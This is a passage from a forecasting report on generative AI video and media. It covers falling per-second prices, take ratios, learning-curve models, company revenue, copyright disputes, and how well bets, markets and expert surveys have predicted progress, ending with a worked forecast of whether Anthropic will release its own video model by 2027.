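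The rate of price decline depends almost entirely on the starting point. The price fell by 7% a year from Nova Reel to Omni 1.2, but by 64% a year if we start from Veo 2 and 84% if we start from Veo 3's first price. Nova Reel made short, silent clips, so the 7% figure leaves out most of what customers gained. Veo 2 is the fairest starting point because it and Omni 1.2 were each Google's leading video model when they went on sale. Even this comparison understates the improvement, since Omni 1.2 adds sound and makes longer clips.

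### The cost of a usable minute

If we use the take ratio *r* instead of the share of usable clips, a usable minute costs 60*pr*, where *p* is the price per second. For Omni 1.2 at ten takes, that is 60 × $0.07 × 10 = $42.

| Model and resolution | 2 takes | 5 takes | 10 takes | 20 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni 1.2 Flash, 720p | $8.40 | $21 | $42 | $84 |
| FLUX 3 Video, HD | $20.40 | $51 | $102 | $204 |
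| FLUX 3 Video, Full HD | $34.80 | $87 | $174 | $348 |

FLUX costs 2.4 times as much as Omni at the same resolution, but a customer who needs two takes with FLUX in Full HD pays less than one who needs ten with Omni. In the formula, halving the take ratio saves as much as halving the price, but take ratios vary more. The number of takes can range from one or two for a simple product shot to at least 20 for a film like "Air Head". WaveSpeed, which resells access to video models, estimates that getting a character to match across two shots often takes three to five attempts per shot.

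Someone also has to watch every take. Suppose each clip lasts ten seconds and an editor who earns $40 an hour spends a minute judging it. If one take in ten is usable, a minute of finished video requires 60 clips, which cost $42 to generate and $40 to review, or $82 in total. Halving the number of takes would save $41, about twice the $21 saved by halving Omni's price.

Developers have started to reduce the cost of failed takes in ways that a forecaster who tracks only the list price will miss. According to Atlas Cloud, Google said that 360p previews from Omni 1.1 cost a third as much as 720p video. If the same discount applies to version 1.2, ten previews and one final version cost $18.20 per usable minute instead of $42, provided the final version keeps what worked in the preview. Mediasat adds that customers can correct one detail of a clip with a follow-up prompt, which should reduce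 the number of full retakes.

Whether $82 is cheap depends on what it replaces. *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, puts the cost of conventional business video at more than $12,000 per finished hour, or $200 a minute. A company paying that much can already save money at ten takes, but someone who makes social media posts on a phone for free cannot.

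### Two rules for falling costs

The simpler of the two standard rules is a fixed yearly decline, often called a generalized Moore's law:

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀e^(−*μt*)

Here *P*₀ is today's price, *t* is time in years and *μ* is the rate of decline. Wright's law instead ties cost to *Q*, the total amount produced so far:

*C* = *aQ*^(−*b*)

Each doubling of *Q* cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2^(−*b*), which is 20% when *b* is 0.32. Wright's law makes sense if producers learn by producing, whereas a fixed yearly decline can be assumed without specifying a cause.

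Wright's law and a fixed yearly decline are hard to tell apart in practice. If total output grows exponentially at a rate *g*, Wright's law also predicts that cost will fall at a steady rate, *bg*. Their predictions differ only when that growth rate changes.

Béla Nagy and colleagues compared these and other rules on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). According to a passage quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), they found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was "not far behind". A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one rule made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts helps little.

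Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the fixed decline on 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. They made more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, estimating the rate from the previous five yearly changes, and compared each forecast with what happened up to 20 years later. The errors grew predictably with the length of the forecast, so a forecaster can calculate a range as well as a single price.

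For video, the fixed decline is the only practical choice, because nobody publishes the total number of seconds generated. The calculation for Google's price at the end of 2027 goes as follows:

1. The price fell from $0.35 to $0.07 in 1.57 years, so *μ* = ln(5)/1.57 = 1.02.
2. The end of 2027 is 1.15 years after the last price. The central forecast is $0.07 × e^(−1.02 × 1.15), or about $0.022.
3. The range requires *K*, the typical size of a year's random change in the logarithm of the price. The video series is too short to measure it, but Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also varied more, roughly following *K* = 0.02 + 0.76*μ*. That gives 0.80.
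4. The standard error is *K*√(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*), where *τ* is the forecast period and *m* is the number of years of data. The first term covers future shocks and the second covers error in the estimated rate. The result is 1.13.
5. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard errors either way, from $0.005 to $0.09.

The highest price in the range is 18 times the lowest, and there is a 15% chance that the price will be no lower than it is now. The range may be too narrow, because this version of the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as those Farmer and Lafond observed. They got a better fit by allowing an unusually good or bad year to affect the next one.

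The central forecast also looks optimistic. A 64% yearly decline is faster than the long-run rate of any of the 53 technologies, including transistors (39%) and DNA sequencing (57%). Nineteen months of data are weak grounds for expecting video prices to keep falling faster than all of them. A better starting point is a rate halfway between those for video and transistors, which gives a forecast of about $0.03.

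### Why price can differ from cost

Both rules describe gradual progress, but a seller can change a price overnight. Google cut Veo 3's price by 47% in September 2025, and its computing costs cannot have fallen that much in a day. Google also charged developers $0.35 a second for Veo 2 through the Gemini interface, while PriceMyAI's *Google Veo (Flow) Pricing* lists the same model at $0.50 on Google's cloud platform.

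Some sellers charge less than the cost of generation to win customers or support another business. Activant Capital put Kling's price at 20–30% of Veo 3's and argued that Kuaishou could subsidize Kling with revenue from advertising and live streaming. Google lets anyone with a Google account make Omni clips in its Vids editor at no extra charge, although generating them still costs Google money. A seller short of chips might instead keep its price high while its costs fall.

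A lower price is better evidence of lower costs when the developer also explains a technical saving, several competitors make similar cuts, and the new price lasts. In September 2025, Kuaishou (2025) released a faster version of Kling and said the new version cut creators' cost per video by nearly 30%. Google's latest cut was the same size, but the two cuts came more than a year apart, so they are weak evidence of a pattern.

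### Who pays, and who comes back

Kling has the best public sales data. Kuaishou's *Kling AI Annualized Revenue Run Rate Hits USD240 Million in December 2025* (2026) reported monthly revenue above $20 million, 60 million creators and more than 30,000 business users. A run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it is a good estimate of a year's revenue only if that month was typical.

CIW's *Kling AI hits RMB850M as Kuaishou secures RMB19B round* gives revenue of 650 million yuan for the first quarter of 2026 and more than 850 million for the second. It also cites an annual run rate of $500 million in March. At CIW's exchange rate, second-quarter revenue was about $126 million, or about $500 million a year. Sales therefore seem to have jumped in March, after the release of Kling 3.0, and then grown little during the spring, a pattern not visible in the headline figure of 30% growth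 between the quarters.

Most of Kling's 60 million creators don't pay. Activant Capital lists the standard plan at $6.99 a month. If all of December's revenue had come from that plan, Kling would have had about 2.9 million subscribers, or 5% of its creators. The true share is probably smaller, since businesses pay much more than $6.99.

Kuaishou has not shown that Kling covers its costs. Kuaishou (2026) reported a group loss of 959 million yuan for the third quarter, and RTTNews' *Kuaishou Technology Slips To Loss In Q3* (2026) relayed a warning that spending on Kling and other AI would also hurt fourth-quarter results. The loss is weak evidence about Kling's finances, because advertising and live-streaming revenue fell sharply. In July, outside investors agreed to put about $2.8 billion into the Kling subsidiary, so Kling is unlikely to leave the market soon even if it is losing money.

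ByteDance's Seedance also sells mainly to businesses. 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026) relayed a report that half its revenue came from outside China by November, after foreign sales had grown nearly fivefold in six months. In China, Tencent was among its three largest customers, and manufacturers, retailers, hospitals and other companies outside the internet industry made up more than a quarter of customers. These figures came from unnamed people, and without total revenue they don't show how large the business is.

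The public evidence for Runway is mainly the retention figure above 300%, which could come from a few large customers, and a recent $315 million funding round. Activant Capital said the money was for a move towards world models for robotics and games. Pika, which sells mainly to consumers, has 11 million users, but its last known funding round was in mid-2024.

No company in this group publishes the share of its customers who are still paying after six months. Indirect evidence suggests that the customers who keep paying are those who need new video every week, such as advertisers, online shops, makers of short dramas and corporate training departments. They already have a video budget, and their staff can fix an imperfect clip. Most consumers make a few clips for fun and stop, as Sora's users did. Activant Capital makes the same argument, but it invests in the industry and so has an interest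 in where the money goes. A forecast of commercial maturity should therefore give far more weight to growth in business revenue than to downloads or registered users.

### Copyright disputes

Lawsuits have so far delayed video releases less than their size would suggest. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over images of their characters, and Midjourney released its first video model a week later. Warner Bros. sued that September. In July 2026 Midjourney cited a recent Supreme Court decision in asking the court to drop the claim that it had contributed to its users' infringement (Lidgett, 2026, *Midjourney Seeks To Narrow Disney AI Copyright Claims*). On November 23 the judge was inclined to let the studios pursue their theory that Midjourney had encouraged infringement (Clough, 2026, *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit*).

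After 17 months, the parties were still arguing about which claims could go forward. The evidence may pose the more serious risk. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes a September order requiring Midjourney to copy the image and video data behind five generations of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control. What the lawyers find could raise the price of a settlement.

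The same three studios sued MiniMax in September 2025. A judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2026, according to *AI Firms Can't Shake Disney, WB's Copyright Suit* (Lidgett, 2026). MiniMax has kept releasing video models in the meantime.

The dispute over Seedance 2.0 delayed a release, although nobody had won a court order. ByteDance launched the model in China in February 2026, and users quickly made clips of film characters and celebrities. Disney and other studios sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters* cited a copyright lawyer, Andres Guadamuz, who thought a US judgment would be almost impossible to enforce against the company in China. But ByteDance wanted foreign customers, and the studios could cause problems for it in those markets.

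The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch* reported that ByteDance had postponed a global launch planned for mid-March while engineers added safeguards. Users in China found that the new filters also blocked harmless prompts. Business customers had to commit at least 10 million yuan ($1.45 million) before negotiations could start, and could distribute the results only within China.

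ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on July 31, according to its *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). On August 17 it signed an agreement with the studios' trade group, the Motion Picture Association. The association would not disclose which safeguards the agreement covered, according to the L.A. Times' *Hollywood strikes first AI copyright truce with ByteDance* (2026). TV Technology's *MPA, ByteDance Reach AI Copyright Protection Deal* calls it a memorandum of understanding, a framework for further cooperation. The agreement does not appear to license the studios' films for training.

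凤凰网 attributes Seedance's growth abroad to such agreements. They probably helped, but the better model came out in the same few weeks, and the six months of growth began before either the agreements or the model.

Legal risk can also change what a company builds. Moonvalley trained a video model only on licensed footage, expecting customers to value the legal safety. In June 2026 it joined forces with the AI company Reka and moved its researchers towards robotics and simulation. Activant Capital took this as a sign that licensed data alone could not support a business. The film studio Lionsgate tried to use its own library to build a model with Runway, but the library was reportedly too small.

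### Rules on likeness and labelling

Rules on likeness mostly restrict what customers can make. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Activant Capital counted deepfake laws in 46 states by June 2026. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has negotiated contracts that require consent for digital replicas. A developer can usually comply by blocking certain faces and prompts, so a forecasting question about likeness should cover a particular feature, such as putting a real person into a clip, rather than the whole product.

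Labelling rules are easier to meet. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the European Union scheduled its transparency requirements for August 2026. Google already puts an invisible watermark in every Omni clip. A developer with a working watermark has little reason to postpone a launch, so the forecast for a large company should not include a delay for labelling unless a regulator objects to its labelling method.

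### Turning a legal obstacle into months

Measured from the planned launch in mid-March, ByteDance's delay was four and a half months if it ended with Seedance 2.5, and five if it ended with the agreement. But if foreign sales grew fivefold in the six months to November, ByteDance must have been selling some version of Seedance abroad by early May, about seven weeks after the planned date. Those sales may have come from older models. For a developer that pauses to add filters, two to five months is a reasonable estimate of the delay.

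Legal disputes don't usually lead to pauses. Of the disputes over Midjourney, MiniMax, Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0, only the one over Seedance 2.0 visibly postponed a release. OpenAI tightened Sora 2's rules but kept the app open.

Suppose a developer plans to launch a video model on April 1, 2027, studios object, and the question asks whether customers will have access by June 30. The four cases suggest roughly these chances:

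| Outcome | Probability | Delay | Chance of launch by June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer launches anyway | 70% | None | 100% |
| It pauses to add filters | 25% | 2 to 5 months | 33% |
| A court or a settlement keeps it off the market | 5% | A year or more | 0% |

The overall probability is 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.33, or 78%. Adding the average delay of about a month and a half to the launch date would be misleading, because it moves the launch to mid-May and makes a Yes look certain. The 78% assumes the model would otherwise be ready on time. If the chance of that is only 60%, the forecast falls to about 47%.

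A forecast should include the delay only for the countries the question covers. Seedance 2.0 reached many customers outside China months late, but people in China could use it from February.

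## How well surveys, markets and bets have predicted generative media

Forecasters can often find a published forecast on the question they are working on, in the form of a bet, a market price, a survey result or a yearly prediction. How far they should move towards it depends on how accurate similar forecasts have been. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI forecasting as a whole has too few settled forecasts to judge its accuracy. Only a handful of forecasts about AI-generated images, music, film and games have both a deadline and a clear result. The best documented is a $100 bet about images.

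### The bet on image composition

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor that within three years AI would master composition in images, meaning it would combine objects as the prompt describes. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 usually drew the right objects but confused how they were related, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of the fox the astronaut was holding. Alexander thought a few months of research would fix this, while Vitor thought it would take something close to general intelligence.

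Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Alexander's blog, gives the terms. The best image model available on June 1, 2025 would make ten pictures of each of these scenes:

1. In stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. In oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. As digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
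4. As a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. In pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

| Date | Model | Scenes passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | 3 | Alexander |
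| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | 1 | Independent raters |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 | Independent raters |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Independent raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (Google) | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; the bet's judge agreed he had won |

Alexander first declared victory after three months in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead and accepted a robot in a small hat as a farmer. His readers objected, and he withdrew his claim after Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat. According to Surge AI, no llama had a bell on its tail, and most of the basketballs weren't red.

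That December, Metaculus asked whether a model would, in Chen's judgment, win the bet during 2023. Its 85 forecasters put the chance at 90% (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022). Alexander recalled prediction markets putting it at 62%. Both forecasts favored a win, but no model won in 2023. When Surge AI repeated the test in January 2024, DALL·E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten pictures and the farmer in two, but it failed all ten attempts at each of the other scenes.

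Some traders were furious with Chen, but his company had judged carefully. Two of the astronaut pictures were close, so Surge AI showed them to people who write image descriptions for a living, without telling them the prompt. None of the descriptions it published mentioned an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. In them, the fox in one picture was floating near the astronaut, and the fox in the other had its tongue out or a cherry in its mouth.

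The 62% forecast is much easier to defend than the 90% one. When the question opened, the best model had passed only one scene, and forecasters had to predict both the technology's progress and the rulings of a judge who had already shown he was strict. Still, one miss does not prove that 90% was a bad forecast, since one in ten such forecasts should fail, and DALL·E 3 fell only one scene short.

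GPT-4o passed all five scenes on the first try on June 1, 2025. OpenAI had released the model's image feature that March, about 15 months after the Metaculus deadline. The crowd was right about the direction but too early on the date. Alexander's estimate of a "few months" was also far too early, though his three-year deadline was about right. Vitor expected progress to be slower than it was.

### Whether five prompts show that composition is solved

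Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered composition. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he argued that because the five prompts had been public for three years, they could have entered the training data, and a developer could have trained a model on similar pictures. He then asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

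Alexander had already conceded part of this. His post included a harder prompt, for a picture with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven, that GPT-4o got wrong. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He expected such failures to disappear when AI agents could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. He thought that understanding is only matching deeper patterns, and that people who said AI could never do something without "real understanding" had so far been wrong.

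Marcus's own tests weaken the idea that GPT-4o had merely memorized the answers. It correctly drew a scene he made up, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. The prompts it failed mostly asked for bodies and objects with the wrong number of parts, which few training pictures show. GPT-4o had learned to combine ordinary objects in new ways, but not to follow every instruction. Marcus is right that this falls short of mastery, though the progress didn't need the new kind of AI that sceptics had demanded, as Alexander argued.

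Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. But on a related question, traders in June 2026 gave a 40% chance that he would still be able to make language models commit egregious errors in 2028, according to Accrue's *Markets by Scott Alexander*.

### The market on a full-length film

Alexander also started the largest public market on generated video, a Manifold market on whether AI would be able to make a complete, high-quality film from a single prompt by early 2028. About 4,400 traders had bet on it by April 2026. The example prompt is a request for a 120-minute crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars. The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production, though "pretty good" is enough. The AI need not be public as long as someone confirms that it exists.

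The last column below shows what the price would have been if traders had learned nothing after February 2025 and had adjusted only for the time remaining. The calculation uses a constant hazard rate and a deadline of January 1, 2028. A price of 40% with 2.85 years left implies a rate of −ln(0.6)/2.85, or 0.18 a year.

| Date | Price | Recent news | Price from passing time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
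| Early February 2024 | About 30% | – | – |
| February 19, 2024 | About 40% | OpenAI's demonstration of Sora | – |
| February 23, 2025 | 40% | – | 40% (starting point) |
| May 24, 2025 | 38% | Google's release of Veo 3, with sound | 37% |
| April 2026 | 26% | OpenAI's decision to close Sora | 26% |
| June 10, 2026 | 32% | Google's release of Gemini Omni | 24% |

The rise in February 2024 was reasonable. It multiplied the odds by about 1.6, a modest response to a demonstration of minute-long clips, since earlier systems had managed only a few seconds. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), Alexander described what he called the dumbest possible way to make a film, in which a language model writes a plot, expands it into 100 points, and has Sora generate a minute for each. He admitted it wouldn't work yet, but thought it needed only gradual improvement. Metaculus forecasters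 expected AI feature films by 2030, which is consistent with 40% by early 2028.

A trader with a large bet against the film thought Sora was no reason to update. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, the trader praised the picture quality but pointed to people who sank into the ground or changed clothes mid-clip, and expected more of these faults when there were several characters. That was a good prediction of the films people made in 2026. Someone who had expected Sora to be exactly that good had no reason to update, but the average trader evidently had not expected that.

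Some traders overreacted to Sora's closure. One, apparently a bot, called it a major negative signal and put the chance of a film at 12–15%. Others replied that OpenAI had not said it was ending research, and that Sora already seemed to have fallen behind Google's Veo, with ByteDance's Seedance close behind. The second argument is stronger, because only one developer has to succeed. By April the price was no lower than passing time alone would explain. That comparison assumes a constant rate, which probably exaggerates the effect of time, since a film should become more likely each year as models improve. A few points of the fall may therefore have come from the closure, which seems about right with one fewer rich company improving video.

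The June price is harder to justify. In July an amateur filmmaker published *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, which describes an attempt to have AI agents adapt William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*. The film runs 1 hour 48 minutes and was made with 12 models from five companies. The agents generated 6,358 clips and used 849 of them. At Google's price at the time, all 6,358 clips would have cost about $5,100.

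The filmmaker considered the result a failure, even though a person had helped throughout and typically wrote around 400 lines of corrections after a viewing. The agents could run the software for hours without supervision, but they judged time poorly. They first planned a 49-minute film, then tried to fit several actions and a conversation into eight seconds. They also forgot corrections. Shots that had failed once were much more likely to fail again, so retrying helped less than it would have if each attempt had the same independent chance of success.

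In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a four-minute video with two characters, a fairly coherent plot and no glaring visual faults. She gave a 20% chance that it could make a film of more than ten minutes that she couldn't easily tell from a festival entry. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by August 13 she had found no example of either. Several companies advertised the ability to make the four-minute video, but their best examples were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. She still thought the four-minute video was on track for December.

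A 120-minute studio-quality film is 30 times as long as Cotra's easier test and has to meet a far higher standard. FutureSearch called such a film highly improbable by January 2028, but thought a large company might privately demonstrate a system in which a language model directs other models. It cited Google's partnership of about $75 million with the film company A24. In December 2026, with 13 months left, a probability of about 10% is easier to defend than 32%. The main reason not to go lower is the rapid progress in AI agents.

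Much of the remaining doubt comes from the wording. One trader asked whether a film that a coding agent had scripted and edited would count. Another thought it should if a person could order each film with about 20 seconds of prompting, but this was only that trader's interpretation. The quality standard matters even more. In a sister market on Manifold, the film only has to match famously bad ones such as *The Room*, and the price was 68% in September 2024.

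### What surveys of researchers predicted

Surveys reach many more experts than a bet does, but they have included few questions about pictures or video. Their clearest media question is about music. In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked machine learning researchers when AI would produce a song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a particular artist. The median answer was about 11 years, or 2027. The median was nearly the same for a song good enough to reach the US top 40.

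The organization repeated the survey in 2023 with almost the same questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and 2,778 researchers took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that together they gave AI at least a 50% chance of producing, by 2028, a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. The expected date had barely changed despite seven years of progress. The same researchers' estimate for AI that outperforms people at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year, as Sarma and colleagues note.

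The forecast for songs looks about right, or slightly late. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos published a test in which 97% of 9,000 people failed to identify which of three tracks were fully AI-generated. Random guesses would be wrong seven times in eight, so the listeners did no better than chance. But this test was easier for AI than the researchers' task, because the listeners were not experts and the tracks did not have to pass for the work of a known musician.

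Researchers' forecasts were at most a few years off for songs but nearly three decades too late for mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Sarma and colleagues found that rewording a survey question about the same milestone could shift the median forecast by 10 to 15 years. A forecaster should check the exact task in the survey before quoting its date, especially when a summary shortens the task to "AI music" or "AI film".

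The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts by experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction). It concentrates on work and software, so it offers little direct help with media. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks 80% of the time by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. These forecasts matter to the film question only because agents might assemble the film, and the July attempt suggests that agents' ability to work for a long time was not the main obstacle.

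### Yearly predictions about music, film and games

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in its next edition. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all 69 predictions graded so far. Six are about generated media or its audience. The last column shows the result of reading each prediction's wording more strictly.

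| Prediction | Made in | Published grade | Stricter grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative audio tools attract over 100,000 developers | 2022 | Hit | Partial |
| A Hollywood-grade production uses generative AI for visual effects | 2023 | Hit | Hit |
| An AI song reaches the US top ten or Spotify's top hits of 2024 | 2023 | Hit | Miss |
| A game built around generative AI becomes a breakout success | 2024 | Miss | Miss |
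| A game generated in real time is the year's most watched on Twitch | 2025 | Miss | Miss |
| A film made largely with AI wins major praise and causes a backlash | 2025 | Partial | Partial |

The grade for the song is the most doubtful. One of the two songs cited, "Heart on My Sleeve", imitated the singers Drake and The Weeknd and came out in April 2023, before the prediction. The other reached number 27 on the German chart, which is not one of the two charts the prediction named. For audio tools, the report relied on two companies' claims of over a million users each, but those users are not necessarily developers.

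If a partial counts as half a point, the published grades total 3.5 out of 6, or 58%, almost the same as the 57% that State of AI Report (2026) calculates for all its predictions. The stricter grades give 33%. The report warns readers that it grades its own predictions. It deserves credit for printing its reasons, which make this check possible.

The predictions about games missed by a wide margin. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* agreed that the 2024 prediction had failed, and found that nobody had produced an AI game that was "even anything halfway decent". A year later, GamesBeat's *Twitch's State of Gaming 2026 report shows growing interest in indies* listed the most watched games as League of Legends, Counter-Strike, Grand Theft Auto 5, Valorant and World of Warcraft, all familiar titles from conventional studios. The film prediction did better. The AI short *Thanksgiving Day*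 won a festival's public vote, and the cinema chain AMC then declined to show it after a backlash.

The two predictions about professional tools did well. Under the stricter grades, none of the four that needed a large audience fully came true, and counting one partial success as half gives those four a success rate of 12.5%. Four cases are too few to establish a reliable rate, but they are a reason to start with a low probability when someone predicts that an AI film or game will be a hit within a year. By the report's own assessment, its misses were mostly about "timing, more than direction".

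### What executives predicted

Executives' predictions follow a similar pattern. At the start of 2025 David Ding, a co-founder of the AI music company Udio, looked forward in *Generated video with music, sound effects, and dialogue* to video models that would also produce speech, music and sound effects. Google released Veo 3, which generates sound with its video, that May. Ding also described a useful product well, imagining a screenwriter who would generate 1,000 takes as a rough draft and then hire a videographer and actors to make the final film.

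Tencent's December 2025 prediction that AI feature films would see a breakthrough within a year is harder to score. People assembled feature-length AI films in 2026, so the prediction was right about length. The films' poor reviews count against it if a breakthrough also means a film that audiences like. Tencent sells both AI and entertainment, so it had a reason to be hopeful.

Other predictions can't be scored because they have no date. Scientific American cites a BBC interview in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said high school students might make feature-length AI films in the coming years. That could already be true or take another decade, depending on how good the films have to be. Bob Iger's remark that Sora videos would soon be on Disney+ was specific enough to score. It proved wrong because OpenAI closed the product, not because the model couldn't make the videos.

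### Whether forecasters underestimated media too

Recent forecasts have underestimated progress in most other areas of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if leaders expected something in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

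Todd himself greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He predicted 23% on a programming test by the same date, but AI scored 53% a year before then. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

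Forecasts over a single year have sometimes been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasts were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark score for 2025 but badly underestimated revenue. The bias Todd found is therefore strongest for forecasts that reached into 2026, when progress sped up.

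None of the forecasts Todd discusses is about images, music or video, so his result may not apply to them. Cotra's scoring is more useful because she made predictions about several fields on the same day. By August she judged mathematics well ahead of her expectations, games slightly ahead and video roughly on track. Her games category covered both playing and designing games, but the design predictions were about simple text and picture games, far simpler than a hit on Twitch.

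The difference likely exists because proofs and programs are easier to check than films, and because developers have shifted computing power towards coding. The filmmaker behind the July attempt had expected faster progress in January 2026, and blamed the slowdown on the leading companies no longer competing to make the best video generator.

Forecasts of generative media have been too late about some things and too early about others. Sceptics such as Vitor expected models to gain abilities later than they did, as did anyone who assumed that a 90-minute film would have to wait for a model that could generate 90 minutes in a single clip. Enthusiasts set dates too early for passing strict tests, as on Metaculus in 2023, and for winning audiences, as with games. Moving every media forecast earlier to correct for Todd's bias would make the enthusiasts' errors worse. It is safer to move only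 forecasts of when models will be able to do something at all, and only slightly, and to treat predictions of popular success as probably too early.

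## Two forecasts worked from start to finish

Forecasters with good records often start from a base rate and then adjust it for the facts of the case. In February 2024, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten tried software from FutureSearch that follows the same steps. It gave Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras, a 35% chance of having 10,000 residents by 2026, partly because 55% of well-funded zones had reached that size after seven years. Alexander guessed that about 400 people lived there and would have said 5%. But when asked how many residents Próspera would have, the software estimated 600, with an 80% range of 100 to 2,000.

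Those two answers cannot both be right. The base rate came from zones that had little in common with Próspera, and rewording the question revealed the problem. Both forecasts below get a similar check. They use information up to December 5, 2026. The word "judgement" marks any number that another careful forecaster might set differently.

### Will Anthropic release its own video model by the end of 2027?

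This forecast uses the criteria of the model question given earlier, which require the model to be Anthropic's own. In November 2026 the music company Suno launched a video tool that uses MiniMax's H3 model with further training on Suno's data, according to Mediasat's *AI Music Service Suno Launches Music Video Generation* (2026). If Anthropic did the same, Claude's users would have generated video, but the answer would still be No. The chance that Claude offers generated footage by any route, including renting a model, is perhaps 30% (judgement).

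For the remaining 1.07 years, the hazard rate gives a starting probability of 23% from the record of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or 13% from Anthropic's history alone. Adding xAI, from its launch in July 2023 to its release of video in about August 2025, would raise the 23% to 27%, but xAI does not belong in the reference class because Anthropic has no social network to create as much demand for video (judgement). Social Media Today's *xAI Releases Updated Video Generation Process in Grok* (2026) relays xAI's figure of 1.245 billion videos in 30 days. Even at five seconds each, that is 6.2 billion seconds in a month, more than the 5 billion seconds in total at which building became cheaper than renting in the earlier example.

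The adjustment multiplies odds, as in the forecast of Sora's closure:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Counting developers shows why this works. If 1,000 developers each have a 23% chance of entering, about 230 will enter and 770 will not. Suppose 24% of the future entrants and 80% of the others tell investors that they are not focusing on video. That makes 55 entrants and 616 others, so a developer that has said this has a 55/671, or 8%, chance of entering. The formula gives the same answer. The initial odds are 230/770, or 0.30, and multiplying them by the ratio 24/80, or 0.3, gives odds of 0.09, which is a probability of 8%.

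The ratio for Anthropic's stated policy comes from those percentages, which are judgements. The share filing, as Znews translates it, describes only the company's *current* focus, so the policy could change. In the Davos interview, according to the transcript Chiang gives in *Read With Me*, Amodei did not anticipate needing video generation but admitted that he didn't know what would happen. The filing and the interview express the same policy, so they share one ratio.

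Anthropic's own history already reflects most of that policy's effect, but the filing also bears on timing. OpenAI took almost two years to get from hiring Sora's researchers to releasing the product. A company not focused on video in October 2026 had only 14 months left, so a milder ratio of 0.7 applies to the 13%.

The rented alternatives are also new. Anthropic sells Runway's tools in its store and lets users open a Claude Motion animation in seven outside products, including Luma AI and HeyGen. These options weaken the case for building its own model, but Anthropic could also learn from them how much its customers want generated footage. A ratio of 0.8 allows for both effects.

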